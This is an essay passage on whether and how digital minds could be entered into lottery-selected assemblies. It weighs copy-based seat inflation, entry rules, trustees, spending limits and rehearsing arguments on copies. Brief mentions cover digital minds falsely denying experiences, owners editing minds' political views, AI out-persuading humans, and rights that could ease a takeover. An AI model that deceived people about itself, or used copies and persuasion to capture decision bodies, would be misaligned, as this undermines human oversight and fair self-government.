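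The all-affected principle depends on what counts as an interest. A chess program works towards a goal that a law could stop it from reaching, but so does a virus, and nobody wants to give viruses a say. One could limit the principle to beings with conscious experiences, which would still include dogs and small children. Limiting it to beings that can form and revise a plan for their lives would exclude both, and would seem to imply that their interests don't count at all.

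Whom the all-subjected principle includes depends on what it takes to be subject to a law. If legal personhood is enough, parliament can include anything it likes. Companies are already legal persons, and New Zealand has given a river the same status. A lobby could then get its digital minds into the lottery by getting one statute changed. A stricter version requires the ability to understand and follow the law, and an even stricter one requires the ability to judge whether the law deserves obedience. Today's AI systems can follow many rules, but philosophers disagree about whether any machine could make that moral judgement.

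Members of an assembly have to listen, argue and decide, so it seems reasonable to require them to have both interests and judgement. A digital mind might have only one of these. It might feel pain but be unable to follow an argument, or reason well about justice but feel nothing.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI system could be a person for political purposes even if it felt nothing. They start from Rawls, who counted someone as such a person if she had two moral powers: a sense of justice, meaning the ability to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation, and the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life. They think neither power requires consciousness, so an AI system with both would be a person entitled to full political rights.

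They give several reasons for not adding consciousness to Rawls's test. Reasonable people disagree about what consciousness is, and no human could prove to a determined sceptic that she is conscious. Examining citizens' inner lives before letting them vote would insult them. If rights depended on how much someone felt, a person with a reduced capacity for pleasure would rank below her neighbours.

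These are strong arguments against letting officials test for consciousness, but weaker ones against the view that a being without feelings has nothing at stake when an assembly sets rents. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that welfare matters because autonomous agents choose to pursue it, so a system with its own aims would have something to lose.

They do not believe any current AI system has the two powers, and they expect a future one to have them only if somebody deliberately builds them in. That makes their test awkward to use for a lottery, because the companies that designed artificial persons would also decide how many there were.

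*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) uses an imaginary example to argue for inclusion. In 2080 a company called OpenMind uses scans of thousands of human brains to create an emulation, Emma, and plans to sell the labour of her copies cheaply. Emma's mind works much like an ordinary adult's, but she can't vote, own property or make a contract. OpenMind also stops her from developing political views, in case they annoy customers. Bradley and Saad count this disenfranchisement as one of ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her, because a rational being has a significant interest in having a say over the arrangements she lives under.

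Their description of Emma's training also gives the best argument against entering her in a lottery while OpenMind owns her. When she starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief. Landlords in nineteenth-century Britain could punish tenants for voting the wrong way until the secret ballot hid their votes. A secret ballot would not protect Emma, because OpenMind could change her opinion before she voted. If a lottery picked her, OpenMind would in effect hold the seat. To treat her justly, a country would have to free her from OpenMind's control as well as enter her in the lottery.

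Bradley and Saad assume that science has all but established that Emma is conscious, but they think that even a 1 per cent chance that she has interests like a human's would require OpenMind to justify how it treats her. The philosopher Jeff Sebo argues similarly in the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds* that drunk driving is wrong even if the chance of killing someone is only one in 1,000. This reasoning is convincing about harm, but it doesn't transfer easily to political power. Seats are limited, so giving one to a machine that turns out to have no interests takes it from a person who certainly has them.

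Sebo distinguishes stakeholders, whose interests decision-makers must consider, from participants, who help to decide. A small child is a stakeholder but not a participant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for giving digital people some rights, such as owning property, making contracts and suing humans who harm them. It also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people legitimate power.

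Others want to rule out legal personhood for AI systems from the start. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, a dozen US states have considered bills since 2022 that would do so. They also cite the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose supporters want nobody to design an AI system that deserves personhood, and Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, which holds that AI systems lack consciousness and a moral conscience. The Pope's argument would not apply to a system that did judge good and evil, but the declaration's demand would still make sense, because its supporters want to prevent the dilemma from arising.

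*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how the public would react to digital minds. The median guess was that 60 per cent of citizens would believe that digital minds existed ten years after the first one appeared. The median guesses for public support were 50 per cent for basic protection from harm and 30 per cent for civil rights beyond that. About 50 experts answered each question, and their guesses varied widely. They seem to expect that only a minority would support political rights for digital minds, at least at first.

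### What a copy would buy

In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. The book chapter *Technologizing Democracy or Democratizing Technology* describes a similar problem that already exists online, where people run several fake identities or many automated accounts to make their opinions seem more popular. A website can delete these accounts without wronging anyone, but a copied digital mind might be a real individual with the same moral status as the original.

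An owner of digital minds could gain seats in a lottery by copying them, just as they could gain votes in an election. Suppose the pool contains N people, an owner adds k copies, and officials draw n members, giving every entry an equal chance. The copies hold k of the N + k entries, so on average they win nk/(N + k) seats. The table shows this average for 10 million people and 300 seats.

| Copies added | Share of the pool | Expected seats out of 300 |
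|---|---|---|
| 33,400 | 0.3% | 1 |
| 345,000 | 3.3% | 10 |
| 1 million | 9.1% | 27 |
| 10 million | 50% | 150 |
| 90 million | 90% | 270 |

Each extra seat takes more copies than the last, because the copies increasingly compete with one another. Going from 150 expected seats to 151 would take about 134,000 more copies, four times as many as the first seat would. But this would not deter an owner who could make copies very cheaply.

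Copies would give a company no less influence under a lottery than in an election, though the result would be less certain. Suppose 48 per cent of the 10 million people support a cut in company taxes. If copies could vote, a company would need 400,001 of them to win a referendum. If it instead added 400,000 to the pool for the assembly, the assembly would be evenly divided on average. If members kept their original opinions, the chance of a majority for the tax cut would rise from about 23 to about 48 per cent.

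These figures also assume that everyone accepts the invitation. In the typical minipublic only about 4 per cent of people accept, and an owner could make sure that all its copies accepted. It would then need about 1,340 copies to expect one seat and 400,000 to expect half the seats. A quota limiting digital minds to their share of the population would restore the figures in the table but not improve on them.

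Some owners might gain seats at no extra cost and without trying to influence politics. Shulman and Bostrom expect the number of digital minds to grow quickly as long as their work pays for the hardware. A company that employed a million of them for ordinary business reasons would get 27 seats on average.

The alternative is to regulate the creation of minds, for example by licensing each copy. Bostrom and Shulman think that society would need to be able to govern what happens on any computer that could run a digital mind, including private ones. They suggest that, to protect privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that reports any crime and then discards its memory of the inspection.

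Even a country that did this well would need a rule about which digital minds could enter from abroad. In her interview with Sebo, Luisa Rodriguez asks whether a copy sent from the United States to China would become a Chinese citizen. If living in a country were enough to enter its lottery, an owner could send in 33,400 copies the night before the draw. Companies would also lobby the officials who issued licences, because licences would be politically valuable.

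### Four rules for the draw

Nobody appears to have published a design for a political lottery that includes digital minds, but we can use published premises about copying, moral status and sortition to infer how four possible rules would work. Suppose a country has 10 million people, an assembly of 300, and 10 million digital minds, all copies of a single mind and all owned by one company.

| Rule | Seats the company's minds could expect | How wealth could get round the rule |
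|---|---|---|
| One entry per instance | 150 | Run more copies |
| One entry per copy group | Almost none | Create new originals, or hide that minds are related |
| 30 seats reserved for digital minds | 30 | Crowd out other owners' minds, or lobby for more seats |
| 30 human trustees drawn by lot | None | Control what the trustees learn |

### One entry per instance

This rule is attractive because it counts every individual as one. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. They also think that neither a mind's origin nor the material it runs on affects its moral status. One copy of Emma could be happy while another, in a different city, is miserable. Identical twins each get an entry, and it is hard to see why Emma's copies should not.

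Sebo suggests that what a copy adds to a decision depends on the purpose of voting. If the purpose is to add up preferences, a million minds that reason identically still have a million preferences, but if it is to find the truth by collecting different perspectives, they contribute only one. Landemore's case for lotteries supports both answers, because it is based on both diversity and equal access to power.

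This rule is the easiest to exploit, because an owner could start the copies just before the draw and delete most of them afterwards. Shulman and Bostrom think that very short lives could be common among digital minds anyway, since an owner could immediately replace an outdated mind with the newest version. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that an instance lasting only a few minutes could be a person, because on Rawls's account people exercise the moral powers over a complete life. Their argument is a reason to leave the briefest instances out of the lottery.

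A waiting period would be a stronger barrier. Suppose it costs $1,000 a year to run a copy. One expected seat would cost about $33 million if copies could enter after a year, but about $600 million if they had to wait 18 years, as human children do in most countries. If the copies earned enough to cover their running costs, though, even the long wait would cost their owner nothing.

Officials would also have to decide whether to measure the 18-year wait in calendar time or in time as the copy experiences it. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, a copy would experience 18 years in less than a week. If officials counted experienced time, an owner could shorten the wait by buying faster hardware, so officials would have to count calendar time. A digital mind running at that speed might find this unfair,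 because the wait would feel like 18,000 years.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of copies made through illegal mass-replication, to discourage such copying. They think this is compatible with equal moral status, which does not require equal treatment in every respect. The limit would disadvantage the copies, who did not choose to exist, and it would not affect an owner who copied legally.

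### One entry per copy group

Under this rule, each copy group would share one entry and choose which of its instances served. A group of ten million copies would have the same chance of selection as one citizen. Bostrom and Shulman give the idea some support by suggesting that related instances might hold rights and responsibilities collectively. Two newly made copies may also resemble each other more closely than a woman of 60 resembles herself at 20.

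The rule would also make each entry much more expensive. Bradley and Saad expect that developing an advanced digital mind would take vastly more computing than running it afterwards. An owner would have to pay for development again for each additional entry.

It is hard to decide what counts as a new original. If a little extra training were enough, an owner could turn one mind into a thousand "new" ones. But if only minds built from scratch counted, millions of very different individuals might share one lottery entry. Two of Emma's copies might spend thirty years apart, one as a nurse in Leeds and the other as an engineer in Perth, and come to disagree about almost everything, yet still share one entry with all of Emma's other copies.

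A compromise that gave a copy its own entry once it had changed enough would let an owner train copies to differ in ways that did not affect their loyalty. One might learn Welsh and another chemistry, while both still supported a tax cut the company wanted. Officials could require differences in political opinion instead, but the government would then be deciding which opinions earned an entry. It would be safer to make a new entry take at least as much time and money to obtain as raising a child.

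Some minds might not fit into groups. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that artificial persons could split into duplicates, merge again or return to an earlier saved version. They doubt it would always be clear how many persons such a system contained, and they leave open how many votes it should have. Officials running a lottery would have to decide what happens to the entries when minds from two groups merge. If the merged mind kept both entries, companies could collect entries by buying other minds and absorbing them.

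If a lottery gave each group of copies one shared entry, the group would have to include any human whose brain had been emulated. Otherwise a billionaire could pay for a hundred separate scans of his own brain and claim that each had produced a new original with its own entry. But an ordinary woman who made an emulation of herself would then have to share her chance of selection with it.

### A fixed share of seats

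A country could reserve 30 of the 300 seats for digital minds, however many there were. Copying could never give them more than 30 seats, and humans would keep their majority even if they became a small part of the population. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar guarantee for wealth, suggesting that one could plausibly argue for leaving today's humanity in control of a significant part of all accessible resources, perhaps 10 per cent. They do not apply the idea to seats in a legislature.

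Any fixed number of seats for digital minds would be hard to defend as their population changed. With 10 billion digital minds, each would have about one chance in 333 million of a seat, while each human would have one in 37,000, which is 9,000 times better. With only 1,000 digital minds, each would have a 3 per cent chance, far better than any human's, and whoever controlled those early minds would have a lot of power.

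A wealthy company could also win most of the reserved seats. If there were a million independent digital minds and the company added 9 million loyal copies to their part of the draw, it could expect to get 27 of the 30 seats. The independent minds would be left with 3, so they would lose most from a rule meant to give them a voice. Using copy groups within the reserved share would reduce this problem.

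Brennan and Freiman's objection to treating people as tokens of their groups seems even stronger for digital minds. An emulated nurse would probably have more in common with human nurses than with a system that managed a power grid, yet the rule assumes that the emulated nurse and the system could represent each other.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise a more basic doubt about whether humans and artificial persons should share a constitution at all. The two groups might instead deal with each other as separate peoples, as countries do. Reserving seats for digital minds would be a compromise, but somebody would have to set the number, and companies that owned many digital minds would have a strong reason to lobby for more.

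### Human trustees drawn by lot

The remaining option is to draw 30 people from the human population to speak and vote as trustees for digital minds, much as a court appoints a guardian for a child. No digital mind would enter the draw, so copying one would not win extra seats. Trustees would also be suitable while it is uncertain whether digital minds have interests, because they could defend beings that might have interests without giving seats to machines that might have none.

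Bradley and Saad consider a weaker arrangement, in which OpenMind appoints a welfare officer to protect Emma. They accept that this might be necessary but call it "very far from sufficient", because Emma also lives under the laws and customs of a whole society. Trustees in a national assembly would partly answer this objection, since OpenMind would not choose them and they would help make those laws. But if Emma is as capable as a human adult, she could reasonably ask why she needs a guardian. Opponents of votes for women similarly argued that husbands and fathers already represented women.

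The trustees would need to find out what digital minds wanted, and wealthy owners would try to influence what the trustees learned. An owner could train its minds to say they were content. Bradley and Saad point out that OpenMind has a reason to prevent the appearance of suffering, which is not the same as preventing suffering. According to Sebo, AI companies already seem to train chatbots to deny being conscious or avoid the subject. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, experts' median guess was that 11.5 per cent of digital minds would systematically and falsely deny having experiences. The mean was 23 per cent, because some experts guessed much higher.

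The trustees would therefore depend on engineers to tell them what was happening inside a digital mind, and many of those engineers would probably work for the owners. This makes Bagg's worry about facilitators more serious. A panel on drug prices can hear from patients, but the only witnesses to a digital mind's life might be the mind itself and the company that can edit it. Trustees would need their own inspectors, with a legal right to examine the systems.

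If the number of trustees rose with the number of digital minds, an owner would again have a reason to make copies. But the owner would gain less than under the instance rule, because the extra trustees would be people with their own opinions.

*One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving each citizen an AI agent that would study every bill and vote according to the citizen's preferences. Nobody could gain votes by copying agents, because each citizen would have only one. But the agents would have no say of their own, so the plan would not help digital minds that had a claim to one.

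Entry by copy group seems the best rule for digital minds that no owner can edit, provided that a cap on their seats limits the damage from mistakes about which minds are related. Trustees seem better for minds that still belong to somebody, or whose moral status is very uncertain. A country could move a group from trustees to lottery entry once the group became independent, though owners might respond by setting up minds that were only nominally independent.

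### Small juries and large assemblies

On the merger jury of 12, a view held by 40 per cent of the public could prevail by luck about 16 per cent of the time. Digital minds would make up 40 per cent of the pool under the instance rule if there were about 6.7 million copies alongside 10 million people. They would then win a majority of the jury just as often, and exactly half the seats another 18 per cent of the time. In an assembly of 300, they would average 120 seats and win a majority in about one draw in 5,000.

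This matters most for Bagg's oversight juries, because a country might hold many. If it held 100 a year with 12 members each, about 16 would have a digital majority. An owner could not know in advance which juries these would be, but a company that could bring many appeals could expect some of them to reach a jury that its own minds controlled.

A large assembly is safer only while loyal copies are a minority of the pool. If they made up 60 per cent, the assembly of 300 would have a digital majority almost every time, whereas the jury of 12 would still have a human majority in about 16 per cent of draws. Copies that always voted together could also win without a majority. With 120 of the 300 votes, they would need only 31 of the other 180 members to vote with them.

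A jury that had to be unanimous would be much easier to block. If loyal copies made up 5 per cent of the pool (about 526,000 copies), at least one would sit on 46 per cent of juries of 12, and one could prevent a verdict. Reserving 10 per cent of seats for digital minds would prevent copies from gaining a majority by chance, but that is 1.2 seats on a jury of 12. Officials could give every jury one digital member and one jury in five a second, but any one of them could block a unanimous verdict. A jury of 50 with five reserved seats, needing 30 votes for a verdict, would avoid both problems, though it would cost roughly four times as much to run.

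## Whether a mixed assembly would blunt very large differences in resources

Even if a country stops owners from gaining lottery entries by copying minds, and the draw is fair and seats some of each kind, humans and digital minds may still differ enormously in wealth. The lottery removes only part of the advantage that wealth gives.

### Inside and outside the room

A person's expected influence on an assembly depends on her chance of a seat, the weight she would have in the room if she got one, and the influence she can exert from outside:

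expected influence = (chance of a seat × weight in the room) + influence from outside

The lottery equalises only the chance of a seat. Members' influence within the assembly depends on its rules and on what they can afford to bring with them, and influence from outside depends on money and the law.

Suppose Maria is a nurse with $50,000 in savings, and Orion is a digital mind that nobody owns and that has $50 billion, a million times as much. The pool has 10 million entries and the assembly has 300 seats, so each of them has a 1 in 33,333 chance of being selected. If an ordinary member has one vote, that chance is worth 0.00003 votes. Suppose also that each spends 0.1 per cent of their wealth on influencing the members, which is $50 for Maria and $50 million for Orion, and that every $1 million spent changes one vote, a figure invented for the comparison.

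| Law on outside spending | Maria's expected influence | Orion's expected influence | Gap | Gap if neither could win a seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of $500 each | 0.00008 votes | 0.00053 votes | 6.6 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| No limit | 0.00008 votes | 50 votes | 625,000 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |

The lottery narrows the gap by about a third under either law, while the spending limit narrows it roughly 100,000-fold. Without a limit, Orion could also decide close votes. If 135 of the 300 members already supported a tax cut it wanted, it would need 16 more for a majority, which would cost $16 million, about 0.03 per cent of its fortune.

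These figures depend heavily on the price of a vote. At $100 million a vote, the gap would be about 16,000 to 1 without a limit and would almost disappear with one. Extra spending may also have less effect once every member has heard Orion's case. If influence grew only with the square root of spending, the gap without a limit would still be about 1,000 to 1 at the original price. The lottery therefore helps most where outside spending has little influence on members' votes.

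If the lottery picked both of them and they had equal weight in the room, the limit would leave them with just over one vote each. Without the limit, Orion would have the influence of 51 members.

Enforcing the limit would be harder in a country with digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that campaign finance laws may need revision because they assume people find it hard to coordinate. Orion could divide its $50 million among 100,000 loyal copies, each of which could lawfully spend $500. The limit would have to apply to the whole group of copies and any other minds that Orion funded or controlled.

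Persuasion may also become cheaper. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations in all. On British policy questions, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could earn bonuses. When the researchers held AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come from making more factual claims, whether or not they are accurate. Five to ten months later, its effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though a lobby that approached members just before a vote would not need a lasting effect. Warnings may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*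 (2026) reports that telling people chatbots can be instructed to persuade gave them some protection. These results are only indirect evidence about assemblies, because Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were online volunteers who typically talked to one persuader for 14 minutes, while assembly members hear several sides over weeks.

### Buying time to think

A rich human member can hire researchers, but she has to absorb their work in her own waking hours. Orion, a digital mind, could buy more time to think. Shulman and Bostrom expect that, up to a point, a digital mind that paid for twice as much hardware could think almost twice as fast. At a thousand times human speed, a weekend between sessions would give Orion more than five years to study the bill, draft amendments and prepare replies to every objection. Orion could then have far more influence than its one vote, even though the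 lottery had treated it exactly like Maria.

### Who controls a digital member

A digital member with an owner might have no money and still extend the owner's power, because the owner could alter its opinions or threaten to stop paying for the computer it runs on. An employer can dismiss a human member after her term but cannot alter her opinions in the same way.

An owner might be able to influence the assembly without giving a digital member any opinions. In Bradley and Saad's example, OpenMind keeps Emma apolitical. If 30 of an assembly's 300 members were digital minds trained like this and always abstained, a reform that needed 151 votes would have to win 56 per cent of the other 270 members. This would help anyone who profited from the existing law.

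The assembly could run digital members on its own machines and forbid changes to them during their term. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a further check, in which an earlier saved state of a mind approves or vetoes later changes to it. The assembly could save each member on the day of the draw and consult that version about any proposed change. These measures would not undo anything the owner had done before the draw. A member that had to return to its owner afterwards would also have a strong reason to please the owner while it served. Digital members would therefore need permanent independence and enough money to keep running.

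Even well-meaning people might want to design how digital minds vote. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of digital minds that would reliably uphold protections for humans. They ask whether such precise control over a mind's preferences is wrong, even if the mind would approve. We expect parents to teach children to respect the law, but many people would object to parents altering a child's genes to guarantee it. Openly giving every digital member a commitment to basic rights might resemble an oath of office, but those members' votes for the arrangement would then be no evidence that it was fair to digital minds.

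### Copies that agree

Independent copies of one mind could also weaken an assembly, even if nobody told them how to vote. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying an AI system whose goals do not refer to itself produces a population with identical motives. Two copies that each want lower rent for themselves may compete for the same apartment, but two that want lower carbon emissions share a goal. Assemblies usually ask members to set aside their own interests and judge what is good for everyone, and copies would be most likely to agree on those judgments.

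Suppose each member of a panel of nine has a 60 per cent chance of judging a question correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 73 per cent of the time. If four members are copies that always agree, the figure falls to about 62 per cent, only slightly better than one member alone.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves, the original might have to share its voting power with the copies. An assembly could apply the same rule to its members, so that four seated copies had one vote between them. This would protect the quality of the assembly's judgement but be unfair to copies that had come to differ from one another. Limiting how many members could come from one copy group would make more sense, though it would lower those minds' chances of a seat.

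### Rehearsing on a copy

A lobbyist who wants to persuade a human member can study her background and test arguments on people like her, as consultants do with mock juries, but can't test an argument on her without her remembering it. Bostrom and Shulman warn, in general terms, that experiments on exact copies of a digital mind could find its psychological weaknesses, which an attacker could then exploit across the whole group of copies.

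Suppose a lobbyist has a copy of a digital member, and each argument has one chance in 1,000 of changing the member's mind. The lobbyist could try 10,000 arguments, each on a fresh copy, and expect about ten to succeed. The lobbyist would then present only one of those ten to the real member. If the copies had moral status, the lobbyist would also have created thousands of individuals to manipulate and then discard.

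Athens guarded against bribery by leaving little time to find out who would judge a case, and rehearsal would undermine that defence. If half the digital minds in the pool were copies of Emma, a lobby could rehearse its arguments on a copy months before the draw, knowing that some members would almost certainly be very like her. It might not need to steal a copy, because OpenMind sells Emma's labour and anyone could hire her, so the most commercially successful minds would be the easiest to rehearse on.

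Rehearsing arguments on a copy of a digital member would become less reliable as the hearings went on, because the member would learn things that the lobbyist's copy had not. The assembly could help by keeping members' later states secret and by allowing outsiders to address them only in public sessions, where other members could answer. Bostrom and Shulman propose special interfaces or guardian AIs to protect humans from extremely persuasive systems, and digital members might need the same protection. A country could ban rehearsal, but the ban would be hard to enforce on private computers.

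### One chamber with equal resources per seat

In a single mixed chamber, every member could receive the same speaking time, staff and computing budget. Digital members would run at a fixed speed on the assembly's machines, and humans would get AI advisers that used a similar amount of computing. If this worked, Orion's fortune would give it no more influence in the chamber than Maria had, and humans and digital minds would have to explain their views to each other before voting.

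The closest evidence comes from assemblies that mix citizens with politicians, who have more practice at debate. In the Irish convention that recommended same-sex marriage, trained facilitators ran the small tables, the organisers changed who sat together from one meeting to the next, and members voted by secret ballot so that parties could not enforce discipline. Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum*, found that citizens reported some participants dominating in only 14 per cent of their survey responses, and politicians in 9 per cent of theirs. Politicians held a third of the seats and made 356 of the 916 contributions that note-takers recorded at the tables (39 per cent), about 27 per cent more per person than citizens.

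Farrell and colleagues concluded that the politicians appeared to affect the result on electoral reform, which threatened the system that had elected them. The evidence comes from small surveys and is only suggestive. It still implies that a mixed chamber would be most at risk of this kind of influence when it discussed taxes on computing or the rights of people who own digital minds, because its strongest members would have the most to gain or lose.

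A British trial in 2015 was less encouraging. The organisers ran one assembly with politicians and one without, and citizens in the mixed one were more likely to feel that some members, mostly politicians, dominated. The trial lasted only two weekends, and Farrell and colleagues think the Irish members may have benefited from having longer to get used to one another. But the gap between a politician and a nurse is far smaller than the gap between Maria and a mind that can do five years of thinking in a weekend.

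Belgium has made mixed bodies permanent. *Fusing representative and deliberative democracy* (Simon and Vrydagh, 2023) describes committees in Brussels, established in 2019, that bring together 36 to 45 citizens and 12 to 15 members of parliament. For a similar committee in Wallonia, the website Democracy Technologies mentions experienced facilitators and time for citizens to talk without the politicians. It also cites a study in which politicians harmed the quality of discussion unless they were a very small minority. A mixed chamber could apply this finding by giving digital minds only a few seats, but that would bring back the problems of a fixed share.

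Holding digital members to human speed would also waste some of their ability, and they might reasonably resent it. Bostrom and Shulman argue that freedom of speech may need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws restrict what billionaires can spend on political speech. On this view, an equal speaking limit is an ordinary way to protect other people's political rights. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment with slower AI suggests that the limit would remove much of digital members' advantage in debate, but only the computing budget would limit how long they could think between sessions.

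The advisers could become a new way to capture the assembly. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that build it could influence a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If one company supplied advice to all 300 members, it would have influence over every seat. The assembly would need several suppliers and a way to compare their advice. These rules would not stop Orion from spending money outside the chamber.

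### Two chambers that must agree

A country could instead give humans and digital minds separate chambers and require every law to pass both. Digital minds would then have a veto while they were still few, and humans would keep theirs even if digital minds came to outnumber them a thousand to one. Each chamber could also work at its own speed.

*Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition* gives two traditional reasons for a second chamber: it improves laws through review, and it checks concentrated power while protecting minorities. The second reason applies especially well to humans and digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds that gain far more well-being from them, and 0.01 per cent to humans. Both groups could do extremely well, because digital minds might make the world so rich. Shulman and Bostrom think the harder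 problem is stopping either side from trampling the other afterwards. A veto for each group would let it defend its share.

But vetoes also help people who already benefit from the law. Suppose OpenMind controls 60 per cent of all digital members. In a mixed chamber of 300 with 30 seats for digital minds, it would have 18 votes, or 6 per cent. In a separate digital chamber, the same 60 per cent would let it block any law in the country, including one that would free Emma. Even if the digital members were independent, the human chamber could still block that law to protect the owners. The two-chamber arrangement would work much better if digital minds were already free when it began.

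A mutual veto also sorts citizens by what they are made of, as reserved seats would. Shulman and Bostrom say that anyone who defends special privileges for humans should ask whether their view resembles a doctrine of racial supremacy. A mutual veto is less open to that charge than simple human rule, but it would give members of the smaller group far more power each.

### A human panel with digital witnesses

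A more cautious country could keep every seat for humans and let digital minds speak to the panel as witnesses. Unlike appointed human trustees, the members would have no duty to vote on the digital minds' behalf. An owner could control a thousand digital minds without gaining a vote, and nobody could test arguments on an exact copy of a human member.

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue for keeping large language models, the systems behind chatbots, well away from formal democratic decisions where people have unequal power and resources. They would instead use the models to help citizens find information, organise and hold leaders to account. Their argument concerns tools that humans use, so it supports this arrangement only while digital minds have no claim of their own to take part. Emma could object to being only a witness, much as she could object to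 having a trustee.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) suggests that AI systems could speak in lawmaking for children, animals and future generations without having a vote. It warns that such proxies would fail if they favoured their maker's views or if somebody hacked them. Digital witnesses would have the same weaknesses, and a rich owner could send more polished ones than a poor owner or an independent mind. The panel could choose witnesses by lot from different copy groups and ask inspectors to check whether an owner had recently altered them.

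Humans might still believe witnesses too easily. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The panel would need fact-checkers and a limit on how many claims a witness could make in one session. With those safeguards, the arrangement seems the safest of the three while most digital minds have owners, though its drawbacks grow as they become independent.

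### Equal chances or equal influence

The choice between these arrangements depends partly on how one interprets Rawls's requirement that the political liberties have fair value. One could say, in a view close to Landemore's, that a lottery meets this requirement by giving everyone an equal chance of a seat. Nobody has kept anyone out, even though some members will argue better than others, as in any meeting.

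One could also argue that fair value requires members to have equal influence once seated. Maria's seat would be worth little to her if Orion had already prepared an answer to everything she might say. Supporters of this view would insist on equal staff, speaking time and computing power, even if that made the assembly less clever.

Expected influence is the chance of getting a seat multiplied by the number of votes the seat carries, so a better chance can make up for fewer votes. Someone with one chance in 33,333 of a seat with one vote has the same expected influence as someone with one chance in 333,333 of a seat with ten votes. But most people would object to an assembly in which some members had ten votes each, whatever their odds of being chosen. Giving every member one vote isn't enough either, because with separate chambers, members of the smaller group would have a far better chance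 of serving.

Digital minds make this disagreement harder because Rawls's standard applies to citizens who are equally able. Money can buy humans an education, but it can't make them think a thousand times faster. Orion could buy that speed and then claim that its greater influence is fair because it is more able than Maria. If we accepted this claim, wealth would count as ability and the standard would no longer limit the influence of the wealthy. The better interpretation is that bought ability does not justify unequal influence, so an assembly with digital members would need to equalise computing power as well as chances of a seat.

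For most people outside the assembly, the limit on spending would matter more than either form of equality. Maria will almost certainly not be chosen in any particular draw, so equal speaking time would do nothing for her directly. Without the limit, Orion could still spend its $50 million on the people who were chosen.
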